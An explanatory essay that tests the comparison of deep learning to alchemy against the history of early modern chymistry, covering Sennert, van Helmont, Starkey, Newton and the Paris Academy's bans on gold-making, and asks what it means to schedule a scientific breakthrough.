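# From alchemy to chemistry, and what the comparison implies for AI

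## Alchemy, chemistry and the claim about AI

The comparison between alchemy and artificial intelligence is an argument from the history of science about whether people can make very capable AI safe. Engineers build today's AI systems by deep learning, which means training large neural networks (programs with billions of adjustable numbers) on data so that they learn abilities nobody wrote by hand. The method works very well, but the people who use it can explain only a little of how a finished network reaches its answers, which is why critics compare the field to alchemy. On the usual view, alchemists distilled, smelted and dyed for centuries without a sound explanation of what happened in the vessel, until chemists found one.

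Alignment is the safety problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on how training data shapes AI models, credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating the problem in 1960. Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with should make sure beforehand that the goal they give it is "the purpose which we really desire". A mistake about that purpose would do the most harm with a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, according to MIRI's *The Problem*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, titled a chapter of their 2025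 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "An Alchemy, Not a Science".

The strongest short version of the argument is that deep learning works without anyone understanding it, as alchemy did, but making a superintelligence safe requires understanding. That understanding comes through breakthroughs, which nobody can schedule. A company that promises to solve alignment by the time it builds a superintelligence is therefore promising something it has no power to deliver.

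### What the argument takes from history

The argument rests on three propositions about the past:

- Alchemists had a craft without a science.
- Chemistry became a science through conceptual breakthroughs. A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea that changes which questions a field asks and how it explains its results. A better product or a finer measurement does not count.
- Nobody could have timed those breakthroughs.

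AI writers did not invent this history. The chemist-historian James Bohning tells much the same story in *The Chemical Revolution* (1999), a booklet for the American Chemical Society. He writes that chemistry in 1761 "could hardly be called a true science" and that one Frenchman, Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier, put it in order within a generation. Bowler and Morus (2020), in a textbook chapter also called *The Chemical Revolution*, describe the older scholarly version, in which chemistry ran almost a century behind the rest of the Scientific Revolution and caught up only with Lavoisier. Somebody who learned the subject from such accounts would readily accept the claims about craft and about breakthroughs.

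Both claims are open to dispute, though, and the one about craft is also ambiguous. It could mean that alchemists lacked a correct theory of matter, which is true but matters little, since scientists in many fields have done good work under theories that their successors rejected. Or it could mean that alchemists had no serious theory, measurement or systematic experiment, and succeeded only by luck. Specialists have spent forty years attacking this stronger reading, which is the one that makes "alchemy" an insult when applied to deep learning. As for the breakthroughs, the historian Frederic Holmes argued in 1989 that chemists earlier in the eighteenth century already had a working science, so Lavoisier can only have transformed large parts of it.

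Even if all three propositions hold for chemistry, the history of chemistry cannot show that they apply to AI. Someone still has to show that deep learning resembles early chemistry in the respects that made chemistry's breakthroughs necessary and hard to time. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares describes a field that moved in the opposite direction from chemistry. AI "used to be a science", in which researchers tried and failed to find a working theory of cognition, and engineers then got results by training enormous networks instead. If the history of chemistry turned out to be wrong, a pessimist could still argue directly from how little anyone knows about the inside of a neural network. Pessimists are also not alone in wanting a proper science of alignment. *You Are What You Eat* calls for a mathematical science that would relate patterns in training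 data to structure inside the model and to the model's behaviour on new cases.

### Three ways to schedule a breakthrough

"Nobody can schedule a breakthrough" sounds like a single claim. It is at least three, because people can mean different things by scheduling.

One is to fix a date, as a builder does when saying that a bridge will open in May. Someone doing this for chemistry in 1760 would have had to predict that a new theory of combustion would arrive by, say, 1780, and have good reason to be confident in that date.

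Another task is to give odds that something will happen by a certain date, which is much less demanding. A forecaster might give a 30 per cent chance of a new theory by 1780, and does this task well if about three in ten of the events given those odds happen.

People also mean making the breakthrough come sooner by adding effort. The question is then whether more chemists, more money or better balances would have produced the theory earlier, even if no one could have predicted when it would arrive with or without them.

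A toy calculation shows how far these can come apart. Suppose that a breakthrough is equally likely to arrive in any year, at a constant rate λ, however long people have already waited. The probability that it has arrived by year t is then

P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.05 per year. The chance of success within ten years is then 39 per cent, and it takes sixty years to reach 95 per cent. Even though these odds are known exactly, they cannot give a useful date for success. If doubling the effort doubles λ, the ten-year chance rises to 63 per cent and the time needed to reach 95 per cent falls to thirty years. The extra effort shortens the likely wait considerably, but the date remains unpredictable.

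In real research, the forecaster doesn't know λ and can only guess the odds, even if extra effort would still help by some unknown amount. Effort may also do nothing for a while if everyone is working hard on the wrong idea.

The distinction matters because different conclusions about AI need different senses. If no one can predict when a breakthrough will come, no company can promise alignment by a given year. Concluding that heavy spending on alignment research would be futile requires the far stronger claim that effort does not make breakthroughs come sooner, and an inability to predict dates is no evidence for that.

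### One field with two names

The claim that alchemists had a craft without a science assumes that we can tell alchemists from chemists. In the seventeenth century, the names did not distinguish them. The historian Newman (2015) writes in *The Problem of Alchemy* that English writers of the time used "alchemy" and "chymistry" largely as synonyms. The French did the same with *alchimie* and *chymie*, and Joly (2014) adds that everyone then knew "al" was just the Arabic article. The German schoolman Andreas Libavius started the tradition of chemistry textbooks in 1597 with a book called *Alchemia*. Conversely, in 1678 Edme Mariotte, a member of the Paris Academy, complained of the "impostures of astrologers and chemists", where a modern writer would put "alchemists".

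The two words named a broad field. Newman divides it into chemical technology (making pigments, salts and strong acids, testing ores, distilling spirits), the preparation of medicines, and chrysopoeia, the attempt to turn other metals into gold. Gold-makers hoped to do this with a substance called the philosophers' stone. Isaac Newton took notes on all three branches, though transmutation interested him most. Experiment was common to the whole field, and Newman points out that the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest examples of "research" and "researcher" in the experimental sense come from chymical writers of the 1670s discussing the analysis of spa waters.

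The words "alchemy" and "chemistry" took on separate meanings late. Newman and Principe (1998), in *Alchemy vs. chemistry*, traced both words and related terms through the languages of the seventeenth century. They found that few people accepted a deliberate distinction reserving "alchemy" for the transmutation of metals before the end of the century, if even then. Nicolas Lemery, who wrote a popular French textbook, did the most to narrow the word, relying on a false interpretation of "al" from earlier textbooks. The evidence in Principe (2015), *Transmuting Chymistry into Chemistry*, places the decisive change in France in the 1720s and 1730s. Etienne-François Geoffroy, a chemist of the Paris Academy, wrote about fraudulent gold-makers in 1722 without using the word *alchimiste*, while the Academy's secretary, Bernard de Fontenelle, regularly used it as a term of ridicule. By 1739 the abbé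 Pluche was praising *la chimie* as a useful science and dismissing *l'alchimie* as an old superstition. Joly treats the words as synonyms in the eighteenth century too, but for France that seems right only for the first decades.

Later historians read the new meanings back into the old books. When they saw "chemistry" in a text of 1650, they took it for something like the modern discipline, and they took "alchemy" for a separate set of practices, mostly gold-making. Newman and Principe call this a historiographic mistake. It makes the argument about craft circular. If a historian files every successful procedure under "chemistry" and every failed one under "alchemy", alchemy will turn out never to have been a science, whatever its practitioners did. The sorting also divides one person's work between two categories. Robert Boyle, whom historians long presented as a sceptic about alchemy,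 looked for the philosophers' stone for much of his adult life. Opinion was slow to change. Principe said in Inside Science's *Alchemy Renaissance* (2011) that *Isis*, a leading journal in the history of science, had begun to accept articles on alchemy only in the previous thirty years.

Newman and Principe proposed a return to the old spelling, "chymistry", for the undivided field. Readers cannot mistake the word for either modern term, so they do not decide in advance which parts of the field were scientific. Eddy, Mauskopf and Newman (2014), in *An Introduction to Chemical Knowledge in the Early Modern World*, report that scholars now widely accept the word and that the Oxford English Dictionary acknowledges it. There is still disagreement about the field itself. *Lead to Gold, Sorcery to Science*, an article in a student journal, describes a reply by the historian Ferdinando Abbri, who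 disputes part of the case for an unbroken continuity between alchemy and chemistry. His objection is at least logically compatible with the shared name, since people can use one name for a field whose practitioners differ a good deal in what they do.

### Elements, oxides and gold

An element is a substance whose atoms all have the same number of protons, the positively charged particles in the nucleus at the atom's centre. Hydrogen has one, carbon six and gold 79. A compound is a substance in which atoms of different elements are bonded in fixed proportions. An oxide is a compound of oxygen with another element.

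Oxides matter here because early chemists handled them constantly under another name. When they heated a metal in air it crumbled to a powder, which they called a calx, and the process was calcination. Zinc gives a simple case:

2 Zn + O₂ → 2 ZnO.

Chemists before 1787 called zinc oxide calx of zinc. The zinc atoms in the powder are still zinc atoms. Heating a calx with charcoal removes the oxygen and leaves the metal, and chemists knew this recipe long before anyone could explain it.

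The persistence of atoms also explains why gold-making failed. In a chemical reaction, atoms swap or share their outer electrons, but their nuclei don't change. Turning lead into gold means removing three of the 82 protons in every nucleus. Breaking a chemical bond takes a few electronvolts, whereas knocking a proton out of a lead nucleus takes several million, far more than any furnace or acid can supply.

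Nuclear physicists can turn lead into gold. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, beams of lead nuclei travel at almost the speed of light and pass so close that their electromagnetic fields sometimes knock three protons out of a nucleus. CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* reports that this produced about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018. Together they weighed 29 trillionths of a gram, and each lasted a tiny fraction of a second.

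Neither seventeenth-century chymists nor Lavoisier could have known any of this. Lavoisier and his colleagues agreed to treat as simple "all the substances that we cannot decompose" (quoted in Bohning). By that rule, gold was an element because nobody had yet decomposed it, so the classification reflected the limits of laboratory technique. It discouraged hopes of transmutation but was far from proving them futile.

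### The main dates

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1661 | Robert Boyle publishes *The Sceptical Chymist*, in which he criticises the accepted theories of what substances consist of. |
| 1666 | Jean-Baptiste Colbert, a minister of Louis XIV, founds the Académie Royale des Sciences in Paris. Its very first topics of study, Principe notes, are chymical. |
| 1722 | Geoffroy reads his paper on the tricks of fraudulent gold-makers at a public assembly of the Academy on 15 April. It appears in print in 1724. |
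| 1756 | The Scottish physician Joseph Black publishes experiments on magnesia and lime. He shows that solids can hold a gas distinct from ordinary air, and that they lose weight when heating drives it off. |
| 1773 | On 20 February Lavoisier writes in his notebook that the experiments he plans seem destined to bring about a revolution in chemistry. |
| 1787 | Lavoisier, Guyton de Morveau, Berthollet and Fourcroy propose a new system of chemical names. |
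| 1789 | Lavoisier publishes his textbook, the *Traité élémentaire de chimie*, with a table of simple substances. |

The table leaves out the phlogiston theory, which Lavoisier set out to replace, because it has no single date. The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl developed the theory early in the eighteenth century. Phlogiston was a substance that bodies were supposed to lose when they burned or calcined. Historians call the change from phlogiston to Lavoisier's oxygen theory, roughly between 1772 and 1800, the "chemical revolution".

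The best chymists in Europe began to abandon gold-making in the 1720s, about fifty years before Lavoisier's notebook entry, though popular accounts tend to treat the end of alchemy and Lavoisier's work as one event. They did not abandon it because of a new theory of matter. Stahl and the Dutch professor Herman Boerhaave, two of the leading chemists of the early eighteenth century, still used the alchemists' apparatus and substances, and Newman judges that their theories of matter were largely identical to the alchemists'.

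## How alchemists worked: theory, experiment and measurement

The alchemists' theory of matter, which Stahl and Boerhaave took over, had made it reasonable to try to make gold. Alchemists thought that every metal was a compound of two ingredients, "sulphur" and "mercury", and that lead differed from gold because it held them in different proportions and in a less pure state. They used "sulphur" for whatever made a body burn and gave it colour, and "mercury" for whatever made a metal shine and melt, as well as for the ordinary yellow mineral and liquid metal. On this theory, correcting the proportions in lead would produce gold.

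Miners seemed to confirm this, since they often found silver in lead ore and gold in silver ore, according to Distillations' *Gold, Secrecy, and Prestige*, a review of Principe's book *The Secrets of Alchemy*. Contemporaries thought that underground heat and water were slowly turning the metals in these ores into nobler ones. Alchemists hoped to make the same change happen faster in a furnace. Geologists now think that hot fluids deposit the metals together, but nobody in 1600 had grounds to think so.

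Philosophers did object to gold-making, but mostly for other reasons. The ninth-century scholar al-Kindi held that humans cannot do what belongs to nature, and the Persian alchemist al-Razi felt obliged to refute him (Newman 2009, *Brian Vickers on Alchemy and the Occult*). By the seventeenth century the alchemists had largely won that argument, and no accepted theory ruled out making gold.

They could also tell when they had failed. Nitric acid, which they called aqua fortis, dissolves silver but not gold, so a yellow metal that dissolved in it was not gold. The philosopher of science Alan Chalmers lists the use of the acid to separate the two metals among the common procedures of sixteenth-century metallurgy (*The Emergence of Modern Chemistry With No Debt to Atomism*). The theory behind the recipes was much harder to test. Nobody had separated gold into sulphur and mercury, so nobody knew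 the right proportions, and an alchemist whose trial failed could blame the recipe and try another.

### Sennert's silver

In 1619 Daniel Sennert, a professor of medicine at Wittenberg who defended gold-making, used a refiner's operation to attack Aristotle's doctrine of how substances combine, which universities had taught for centuries. Aristotle distinguished a heap of wheat and barley, in which each grain stays what it was, from a true combination such as bronze, in which every portion, however small, is bronze. Scholastic philosophers called a true combination a "mixt". On the strict view, copper and tin stop existing as such when they combine, and a new substance takes their place. But people can recover the copper and tin, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century* credits Aristotle with seeing that this was a puzzle.

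Sennert chose silver dissolved in acid, which looked like a perfect mixt. *Chemical Telescopes And The Process Of Science* and the historian Brock, in *Atoms and alchemy*, describe the following procedure. The equations are modern.

1. He dissolved silver in aqua fortis and got a clear liquid: Ag + 2 HNO₃ → AgNO₃ + NO₂ + H₂O.
2. He poured the liquid through fine filter paper. It all ran through, and no silver stayed behind.
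3. He added salt of tartar (potassium carbonate), and a pale solid fell to the bottom: 2 AgNO₃ + K₂CO₃ → Ag₂CO₃ + 2 KNO₃.
4. He heated the solid and recovered the silver: 2 Ag₂CO₃ → 4 Ag + 2 CO₂ + O₂.

The filter ruled out the possibility that the acid had merely broken the silver into fine dust. As far as anyone could test, the liquid was uniform. If the acid had destroyed the silver, then a little salt and heat must have created silver out of something else. Sennert thought it far more likely that the silver had been there all along, in particles small enough to pass through paper. He called the recovery a "reduction to the pristine state".

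Refiners had long recovered silver from acid, often by pouring the solution into a copper vessel, and they took for granted that the silver was still present in the solution. Sennert's contribution was to see that this routine bore on a philosophical dispute.

The silver's return is good evidence that something of the silver persists in the solution, but weaker evidence for particles. The historian Meinel (1988), in *Early Seventeenth-Century Atomism*, points out that some Aristotelians, following the Persian philosopher Avicenna, already held that the ingredients of a mixt survive in it under the control of the new substance. They could accept everything Sennert saw. Sennert was closer to them than the word "atom" suggests, since his smallest particles were particles of Aristotle's four elements, which joined into larger units that a chymist could handle. He also admitted that he could not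 prove how the parts of a compound unite. Meinel judges that nobody in the seventeenth century could have proved by experiment that atoms exist, and that results making them even plausible came only in the nineteenth.

The question nevertheless alarmed the authorities. In 1624 two Parisian scholars, Jean Bitaud and Antoine de Villon, announced that they would publicly attack Aristotle and that the chemist Etienne de Clave would demonstrate their theses, including one in favour of atoms, by experiment. Officials broke up the gathering, arrested one of the organisers, tore up the theses and forbade anyone to spread such teachings, on pain of death.

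### Van Helmont's willow

The Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont used weights as evidence, whereas Sennert had used the recovery of silver. Van Helmont believed that plants, stones and metals all come ultimately from water, and he tested the claim about plants with a willow tree. His account appeared in 1648, after his death, and *Jan Baptist van Helmont (1579-1644)* reprints it in an English translation from the 1660s.

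Van Helmont dried earth in a furnace, put 200 pounds of it in a large earthenware vessel, moistened it and planted a willow stem. He covered the mouth with a tinned iron plate full of holes to keep dust out, and for five years he gave the tree nothing but rainwater or distilled water. Then he weighed the tree, dried the earth again and weighed that too.

| | At the start | After five years | Change |
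|---|---|---|---|
| Willow | 5 lb | about 169 lb 3 oz | gain of about 164 lb |
| Dried earth | 200 lb | 200 lb less about 2 oz | loss of about 2 oz |

He left out the leaves that fell in four autumns, which would only have increased the gain. He concluded that 164 pounds of wood, bark and roots had come from water alone.

The experiment was well designed. *Helmont's Mechanical Experiments* (Ducheyne, 2015) describes it as an attempt to hold everything fixed except the water, and most of the precautions served that purpose. Van Helmont dried the earth both times because damp earth weighs more, and he used rain or distilled water because well water might carry minerals. The result also rules out the natural idea that a tree is made of the soil it grows in, because the pot would then have lost well over a hundred pounds of earth.

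His mistake was to assume that he had listed everything that went in. He reasoned by elimination, and a person who reasons that way has to have all the candidates on the list. Air passed freely through the holes in the plate, and the tree was building itself largely out of one of the gases in it:

6 CO₂ + 6 H₂O → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6 O₂.

Water supplies only the hydrogen in the sugar a plant makes. The carbon and oxygen, about 93 per cent of the sugar's weight, come from carbon dioxide. Van Helmont was partly right that the living tree came from water, because fresh wood holds a great deal of plain water.

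Van Helmont had come across the missing ingredient. In the same book he reasoned that 62 pounds of oak charcoal leave one pound of ash when they burn, so the other 61 pounds must escape as a "wild spirit". He invented the word "gas" for it and recognised the same spirit in fermenting wine. According to the Linda Hall Library's *Joan Baptista van Helmont*, later chemists identified this gas as carbon dioxide. But van Helmont believed that no vessel could hold a gas, and he had no means of collecting and weighing one. It did not occur to him that the gas might have added to the willow's weight.

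Two other doubts concern the numbers. Around 1700 the English naturalist Woodward challenged the assumption that rainwater contains nothing but water. The soil also lost suspiciously little weight. An exercise in a Pearson biology textbook puts the loss at 60 grams against a gain of 74,000 grams, or 0.08 per cent. Minerals should make up about 4 per cent of a willow, so the soil should have lost about 3 kilograms. Minerals in the water may explain part of the difference. Imperfect drying may also explain some of it, since 3 per cent more moisture in the soil at the second weighing would have hidden nearly the whole loss. Even a loss of 3 kilograms would not support the soil theory, because it is a tiny share of the tree's weight.

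The willow experiment was one of several in which van Helmont tried to isolate a system and track the weights. In another, he sealed ice in a glass flask and let it melt on a balance to show that no water had turned into air. The total weight stayed the same. He also reported that water was nearly an eighth heavier than an equal volume of ice (the true figure is about a tenth). Ducheyne reports that van Helmont's relative densities for seven metals, from tin to gold, differ from modern values by less than 2 per cent on average.

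Some of van Helmont's other results were just as precise in form but much less believable. He said he could reduce any solid to a salt of equal weight, turn the salt into water with a special corrosive, and recover all of the corrosive. Chemists know of no such corrosive. He also accepted looser evidence, such as saltpetre dripping in caves, which he took as a sign that stone was turning back into water. He also had a religious motive, because Genesis does not mention God creating four elements. Evidently one chymist could combine good measurement with wishful thinking, so a historian has to judge van Helmont's experiments one at a time.

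### Starkey's notebooks

Van Helmont published finished arguments, but for George Starkey historians also have working notes. Starkey was born in Bermuda in 1628, studied at Harvard and moved to London in 1650, where he made medicines, looked for the philosophers' stone and taught chymistry to the young Robert Boyle. *Alchemy Tried in the Fire* (2003), American Scientist's review of the book in which Newman and Principe analysed his notebooks of the 1650s, describes a routine that a modern chemist would recognise. Starkey began with what earlier writers had said, formed a conjecture about how to make a substance, tried it in the laboratory and recorded his conclusions.

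Newman and Principe, in *Alchemy Tried in the Fire*, call this method "Conjectural Processes and Fiery Refutations". The phrase echoes the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists make progress by trying to refute their own guesses. Newman and Principe also stress how much of the work was quantitative, even in the search for gold.

One of Starkey's products shows why weights mattered. The "star regulus" was metallic antimony with a crystalline star on its surface. To make it, he heated antimony ore, a sulphide, with iron and saltpetre until the antimony separated, and then let the metal cool slowly under a thick layer of slag. In modern terms the iron takes the sulphur away:

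Sb₂S₃ + 3 Fe → 2 Sb + 3 FeS.

By this equation, 100 parts of pure ore need about 49 parts of iron and yield about 72 parts of antimony. Too little iron leaves some ore unreacted, and too much contaminates the antimony. Starkey had no equation, so he could find the right amount only through repeated trials and weighing.

Critics have pointed to a less modern side of the notebooks, in which Starkey prayed for success and recorded that God had revealed certain processes to him. Brian Vickers, a literary scholar who has long argued that the occult sciences contributed nothing to modern science, wrote in a 2008 review that Starkey's life was a story of "quests for revelation" and not a forerunner of industrial or pharmaceutical chemistry. Newman answered that every believer in Providence prayed, and that Vickers was mistaking ordinary piety for the purpose of the work. How often Starkey prayed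 seems less telling than the fact that he tested the revelations in the furnace, like his other ideas. According to American Scientist, some failed.

Vickers also made the broader claim that alchemy, astrology and magic formed one closed system of thought that resisted change. Newman gives strong counterexamples. The author known as Geber, who wrote the most influential handbook of medieval alchemy, told readers they did not need to time their experiments by the stars. Al-Kindi believed in astrology and rejected alchemy, and Avicenna rejected both.

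Starkey's notebooks record the work of one unusually well-educated man, so they cannot show how the average gold-maker worked. Newman and Principe try to place him in a longer tradition by tracing the practice of weighing everything before and after a reaction from van Helmont to Starkey, and then to Wilhelm Homberg of the Paris Academy. They also suggest, more tentatively, that Lavoisier learned it from Homberg. Van Helmont certainly assumed, well over a century before Lavoisier, that weight stays the same through every change.

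### Cover names and secrecy

Starkey's books gave a very different impression of him. He published under the name Eirenaeus Philalethes, "peaceful lover of truth", wrote in allegories, and left out steps and ingredients, a practice historians call syncope.

The allegories used cover names, for which historians use the German word *Decknamen*. Newman explains an allegory that Starkey took from the Roman poet Ovid, in which the god Vulcan catches his wife Venus in bed with Mars and traps the pair in a bronze net. Vulcan was a conventional name for fire, Mars for iron and Venus for copper. Starkey read the story as a recipe for refining antimony with iron and fire, then melting it with copper. This produces a purple alloy whose crystals form a net-like pattern. Starkey thought of the alloy as a step towards the philosophers' stone.

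Seventeenth-century readers had to decode such passages. Newton compiled an "Index Chemicus" of what different authors had said about terms such as "Green Lyon" and "Hollow Oak". Its final version filled 96 closely written folios. He compared the passages, guessed which substance a term meant and tried it in the laboratory. Modern historians work in much the same way, but they know more chemistry and can check Starkey's allegories against his plain notes.

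Laboratory trials are a useful check on a decoding, because a wrong guess about an ingredient will seldom produce the effect that the author described. Principe, who trained as a chemist, has deciphered alchemical processes and re-created them himself. He reports that some of the phenomena in alchemical texts can be reproduced, including some from the *arcana maiora*, or greater secrets (quoted in Călian (2010), *Alkimia Operativa and Alkimia Speculativa*). His book also describes how alchemists used chlorine gas to make red crystals of gold chloride, a process that later chemists lost and rediscovered only in the late nineteenth century. Successes like these are evidence that at least some authors used real substances and had seen what they described. They don't show that most recipes worked, and none of these successes produced gold.

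Alchemists inherited this secretive way of writing from craftsmen, who protected their recipes as trade secrets. They also feared rulers. Some states outlawed making gold because it threatened the currency, and an alchemist who failed to make it might be hanged as a swindler. Some authors just wanted to excite readers. Newman compares alchemists to weapons laboratories and drug companies, whose secrecy nobody treats as a sign of irrational thinking. The motives are comparable, but a drug company's chemists can read one another's reports, whereas Starkey's readers had to guess what he meant by Venus.

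By the nineteenth century nobody could read the code any more, and occultists took the allegories for accounts of the soul. Călian thinks that Newman and Principe go too far the other way and exclude religious alchemy altogether. Newton's laboratory notebooks support them in his case. In 452 manuscript pages, Newman found the word "God" only once, in a passage copied from Starkey. But the notebooks are little evidence about other writers, some of whom may well have used their symbols to mean more than recipes.

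### Boyle, Newton and the older verdict

Like Boyle, Newton worked on gold-making for decades, from the 1660s until at least 1696, when he moved to London to run the Mint. He copied or wrote about a million words on alchemy, and his notebooks record that he remade Starkey's net and star regulus. Leibniz, Locke and Spinoza also took gold-making seriously. When Spinoza heard of a transmutation in the Netherlands, he went to question the silversmith who had vouched for it.

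Newton also drew on chymistry in his optics. Boyle had broken saltpetre and other substances down into components and put them back together, a process he called "redintegration". Newton copied some of these experiments into the notebook where he recorded splitting white light into colours and recombining it, and in his optical lectures of 1669 he used Boyle's unusual word for the recombined light. This influence is easier to document than the larger claim, once made by Betty Jo Dobbs and Richard Westfall, that alchemy shaped Newton's theory of gravitation. Newman (2016), in *Newton's Alchemy*, thinks that claim may go back to a brief remark in a 1968 study.

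Historians of the mid-twentieth century would have found most of this hard to believe. Herbert Butterfield wrote in 1949 that historians of alchemy were "tinctured with the kind of lunacy they set out to describe". Rupert Hall called the theory of transmutation "the greatest obstacle" to a rational chemistry, though he later modified his views. Marie Boas, the leading authority on Boyle, dismissed Sennert as unoriginal, unsuccessful and uninfluential, but Newman has since shown that Boyle used Sennert's experiments without acknowledging them.

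These verdicts made historians of chemistry afraid of ridicule, and Brock says this fear kept them, for nearly fifty years, from considering that alchemy might have contributed to their subject. Few of them read the manuscripts, so the old opinion survived largely untested. Butterfield's generation was wrong on the narrow question of whether the best alchemists measured, reasoned and tested their ideas.

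### Did theories of particles help?

It is harder to say whether the alchemists' theories of matter contributed anything to chemistry. Newman argues that they contributed a great deal. He traces a tradition of explaining matter by particles from Aristotle's *Meteorology* through Geber and Sennert to Boyle. In *Atoms and Alchemy*, he maintains that these chymists' experiments gave convincing proof that matter consists of enduring particles.

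Chalmers (2010), in *Boyle and the origins of modern chemistry*, agrees that Boyle constantly connected his chemistry with a theory of particles, but denies that the theory helped. Boyle held that every property of a body comes from the shape, size and motion of the tiny impenetrable pieces that make it up. Nobody could observe these pieces, so Boyle could imagine whatever shapes would fit a result he already had. Because the theory could be made to fit any result, it could not help an experimenter decide what to try next.

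Meinel describes a quarrel that illustrates the difficulty. The French philosopher Pierre Gassendi saturated water with common salt and found to his surprise that it still dissolved alum. He concluded that water contains empty spaces of different shapes, cubic ones for particles of salt and eight-sided ones for alum. If so, dissolving the alum should not have raised the water level. Jean-Baptiste Morin, an opponent of atoms, repeated the experiment in a flask with a graduated neck and found that the level did rise. Either man may have been right, since some salts raise the level and others hardly do, and the experiment did not settle anything about particles.

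Chalmers contrasts this with Boyle's work on air. Boyle relied on the air's pressure and "spring", which he could investigate with a pump, and his results held whatever air was ultimately made of. Chemists also needed ideas they could investigate without knowing what matter was ultimately made of, above all a clear notion of a chemical substance that enters a compound and can come out again. Following the historian Ursula Klein, Chalmers traces that notion to metal refiners and pharmacists. In 1718 Geoffroy could draw on their practice for his affinity table, a chart of which substances combine most readily with which, without mentioning atoms.

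In *Atoms and Alchemy*, his review of Newman's book, the historian Antonio Clericuzio (2007) admires the discussion of Sennert but doubts that Aristotle, who explicitly rejected atomism, had a theory of particles for the alchemists to inherit. He is also surprised that Newman gives so little weight to the ancient atomists, whom Renaissance scholars read with great interest.

Newman (2010), in *How not to integrate the history and philosophy of science*, replied that Chalmers had confused historical claims with philosophical ones and left the book's main theses untouched. The distinction matters because Sennert's belief in particles could have been poorly supported and still have helped to discredit the strict doctrine of mixts. Newman also argued that Chalmers had misdescribed the mechanical philosophy, citing Boyle's discussion of subordinate causes and Boyle's dispute with the philosopher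 Henry More in the 1670s.

A more modest version of Newman's thesis looks stronger. *The Significance of "Chymical Atomism"* describes alchemists who counted a particle as indivisible if no laboratory operation could divide it. This definition doesn't require anyone to guess at the particles' shapes. It is also close to the claim that some substances can always be recovered unchanged, which Chalmers thinks refiners already knew.

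Chalmers seems right that speculation about ultimate particles gave chymists little guidance. His objection doesn't weaken the evidence that they were competent experimenters, and his own history depends on people who could dissolve a metal and recover it. Both men's accounts contradict the idea that alchemists got results by luck. If Chalmers is right, chemists made much of their early progress without a useful theory of what matter ultimately is.

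### Gases, elements and open publication

Alchemists could weigh solids and liquids well, but they could not collect the gases that many of their reactions gave off or took in. Van Helmont knew that gases existed, and that gunpowder produces enough gas to burst any closed vessel, but this did not help him account for all the weight in a reaction. When Sennert heated his precipitate, about 22 per cent of its weight would have escaped as carbon dioxide and oxygen. A chymist who weighed the solid before and after heating would have found a large loss and had no good way to learn what had escaped.

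They also disagreed on how to recognise an element. Followers of Aristotle counted four, followers of the Swiss physician Paracelsus counted three "principles" (sulphur, mercury and salt), and Van Helmont settled on air and water. Each school could point to experiments, because fire turns most things into other substances. Burning wood gives smoke and ash, and a chymist could call these the parts of wood, though they are largely new substances made by the fire. Meinel observes that without systematic weighing nobody could tell whether an operation had taken a body apart or put a new one together. Boyle saw the problem but did not solve it. He wrote that he had not found a "genuine and sufficient Diagnostic" in any author for telling one kind of body from another, and concluded that people sort substances largely by convention.

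Secrecy made these problems harder to correct. A chymist who could not tell which substances an author had used could not repeat the work, and so could not catch the author's mistakes or build on what was sound. Boyle wrote plainly, but he more than once presented Starkey's results as his own discoveries, which is unlikely to have encouraged others to share theirs. Starkey died in the London plague of 1665 with his clearest accounts still in manuscript. Newton, reading the printed books, had to work out that "Vulcan's net" referred to copper and antimony.

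## Why gold-making left official chemistry

Gold-making vanished from public chemistry in France in the 1720s, before chymists had overcome these weaknesses. Nobody had yet learned to weigh gases, for example, or found a reliable test for an element. Principe looked for a new theory or experiment that could account for the timing and found none. He also found no paper of the period that tried to refute transmutation, according to The Economist's *Alchemists ancient and modern* (2024).

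Earlier opponents had theoretical arguments, but these were old. The physician Thomas Erastus repeated in the sixteenth century some of the objections that Geber had listed in the thirteenth, and critics in the seventeenth added little. The newer theories of matter favoured the gold-makers. If all bodies consist of particles of one universal matter, as Boyle thought, in principle anything can become anything else. Boyle said he had seen lead turned into gold three times. Around 1720 an anonymous French author built a theory of the philosophers' stone on papers from the Academy's own journal.

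Centuries of failure counted against gold-making, but they can't explain why it lost its place in chemistry when it did, since failures had been accumulating just as steadily in 1620. The attacks, however, changed before the 1720s, turning from theory to ridicule and accusations of fraud. Lemery led the way in the 1679 edition of his textbook, where he mocked the gold-makers' weakest theories and declared the whole pursuit a swindle. The charge of fraud was also old, and gold-makers themselves had compiled lists of swindlers' tricks. Principe concludes that somebody must have used the charge more consistently and effectively than before, and he traces this to the Paris Academy.

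### Three bans

The Academy gave chemistry its first stable institutional home and, from 1699, five of the thirty places set aside for particular sciences. It also made chemists answerable to ministers. When Colbert founded the Academy in 1666, he forbade its members only two subjects, astrological prediction and the philosophers' stone. Principe points out that these were also the two subjects most likely to cause political trouble, so the ban was not necessarily an early rejection of pseudoscience.

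Samuel Cottereau Duclos, the Academy's leading chymist, ignored the ban and looked for the philosophers' stone in the Academy's laboratory. The Academy refused him permission to publish a major work on chemistry. After he died in 1685, a journal reported that he had renounced the stone on his deathbed and burned his papers on alchemy. Many of his alchemical papers survive, so the story is at least partly false. Principe thinks it may have been a show for the public, or even invented by the Academy.

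Three months later Colbert's successor, the marquis de Louvois, sent word that he did not want to hear of transmutation. A third minister, the comte de Pontchartrain, repeated the ban in 1692, saying that the king did not want people to believe his coins contained manufactured gold. Principe explains in *Rêves d'or* that some people thought artificial gold inferior to natural gold, and that such a rumour could therefore have lowered the value of the French coinage. The king had reason to fear this only if many of his subjects thought gold-making worked.

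Wilhelm Homberg, who joined the Academy in 1691 and was its chief chemist until 1715, paid no more attention than Duclos had. He was a careful experimenter. The Academy's chemists had repeatedly failed to make white phosphorus, and Homberg succeeded by systematically studying how each condition affected the result (Pérez Pariente 2022, reviewing Principe's *The Transmutations of Chymistry*). He also spent years preparing a special mercury that gold-makers thought essential to the philosophers' stone, following Starkey among others. In a draft textbook of the 1690s, he called transmutation an integral part of chemistry.

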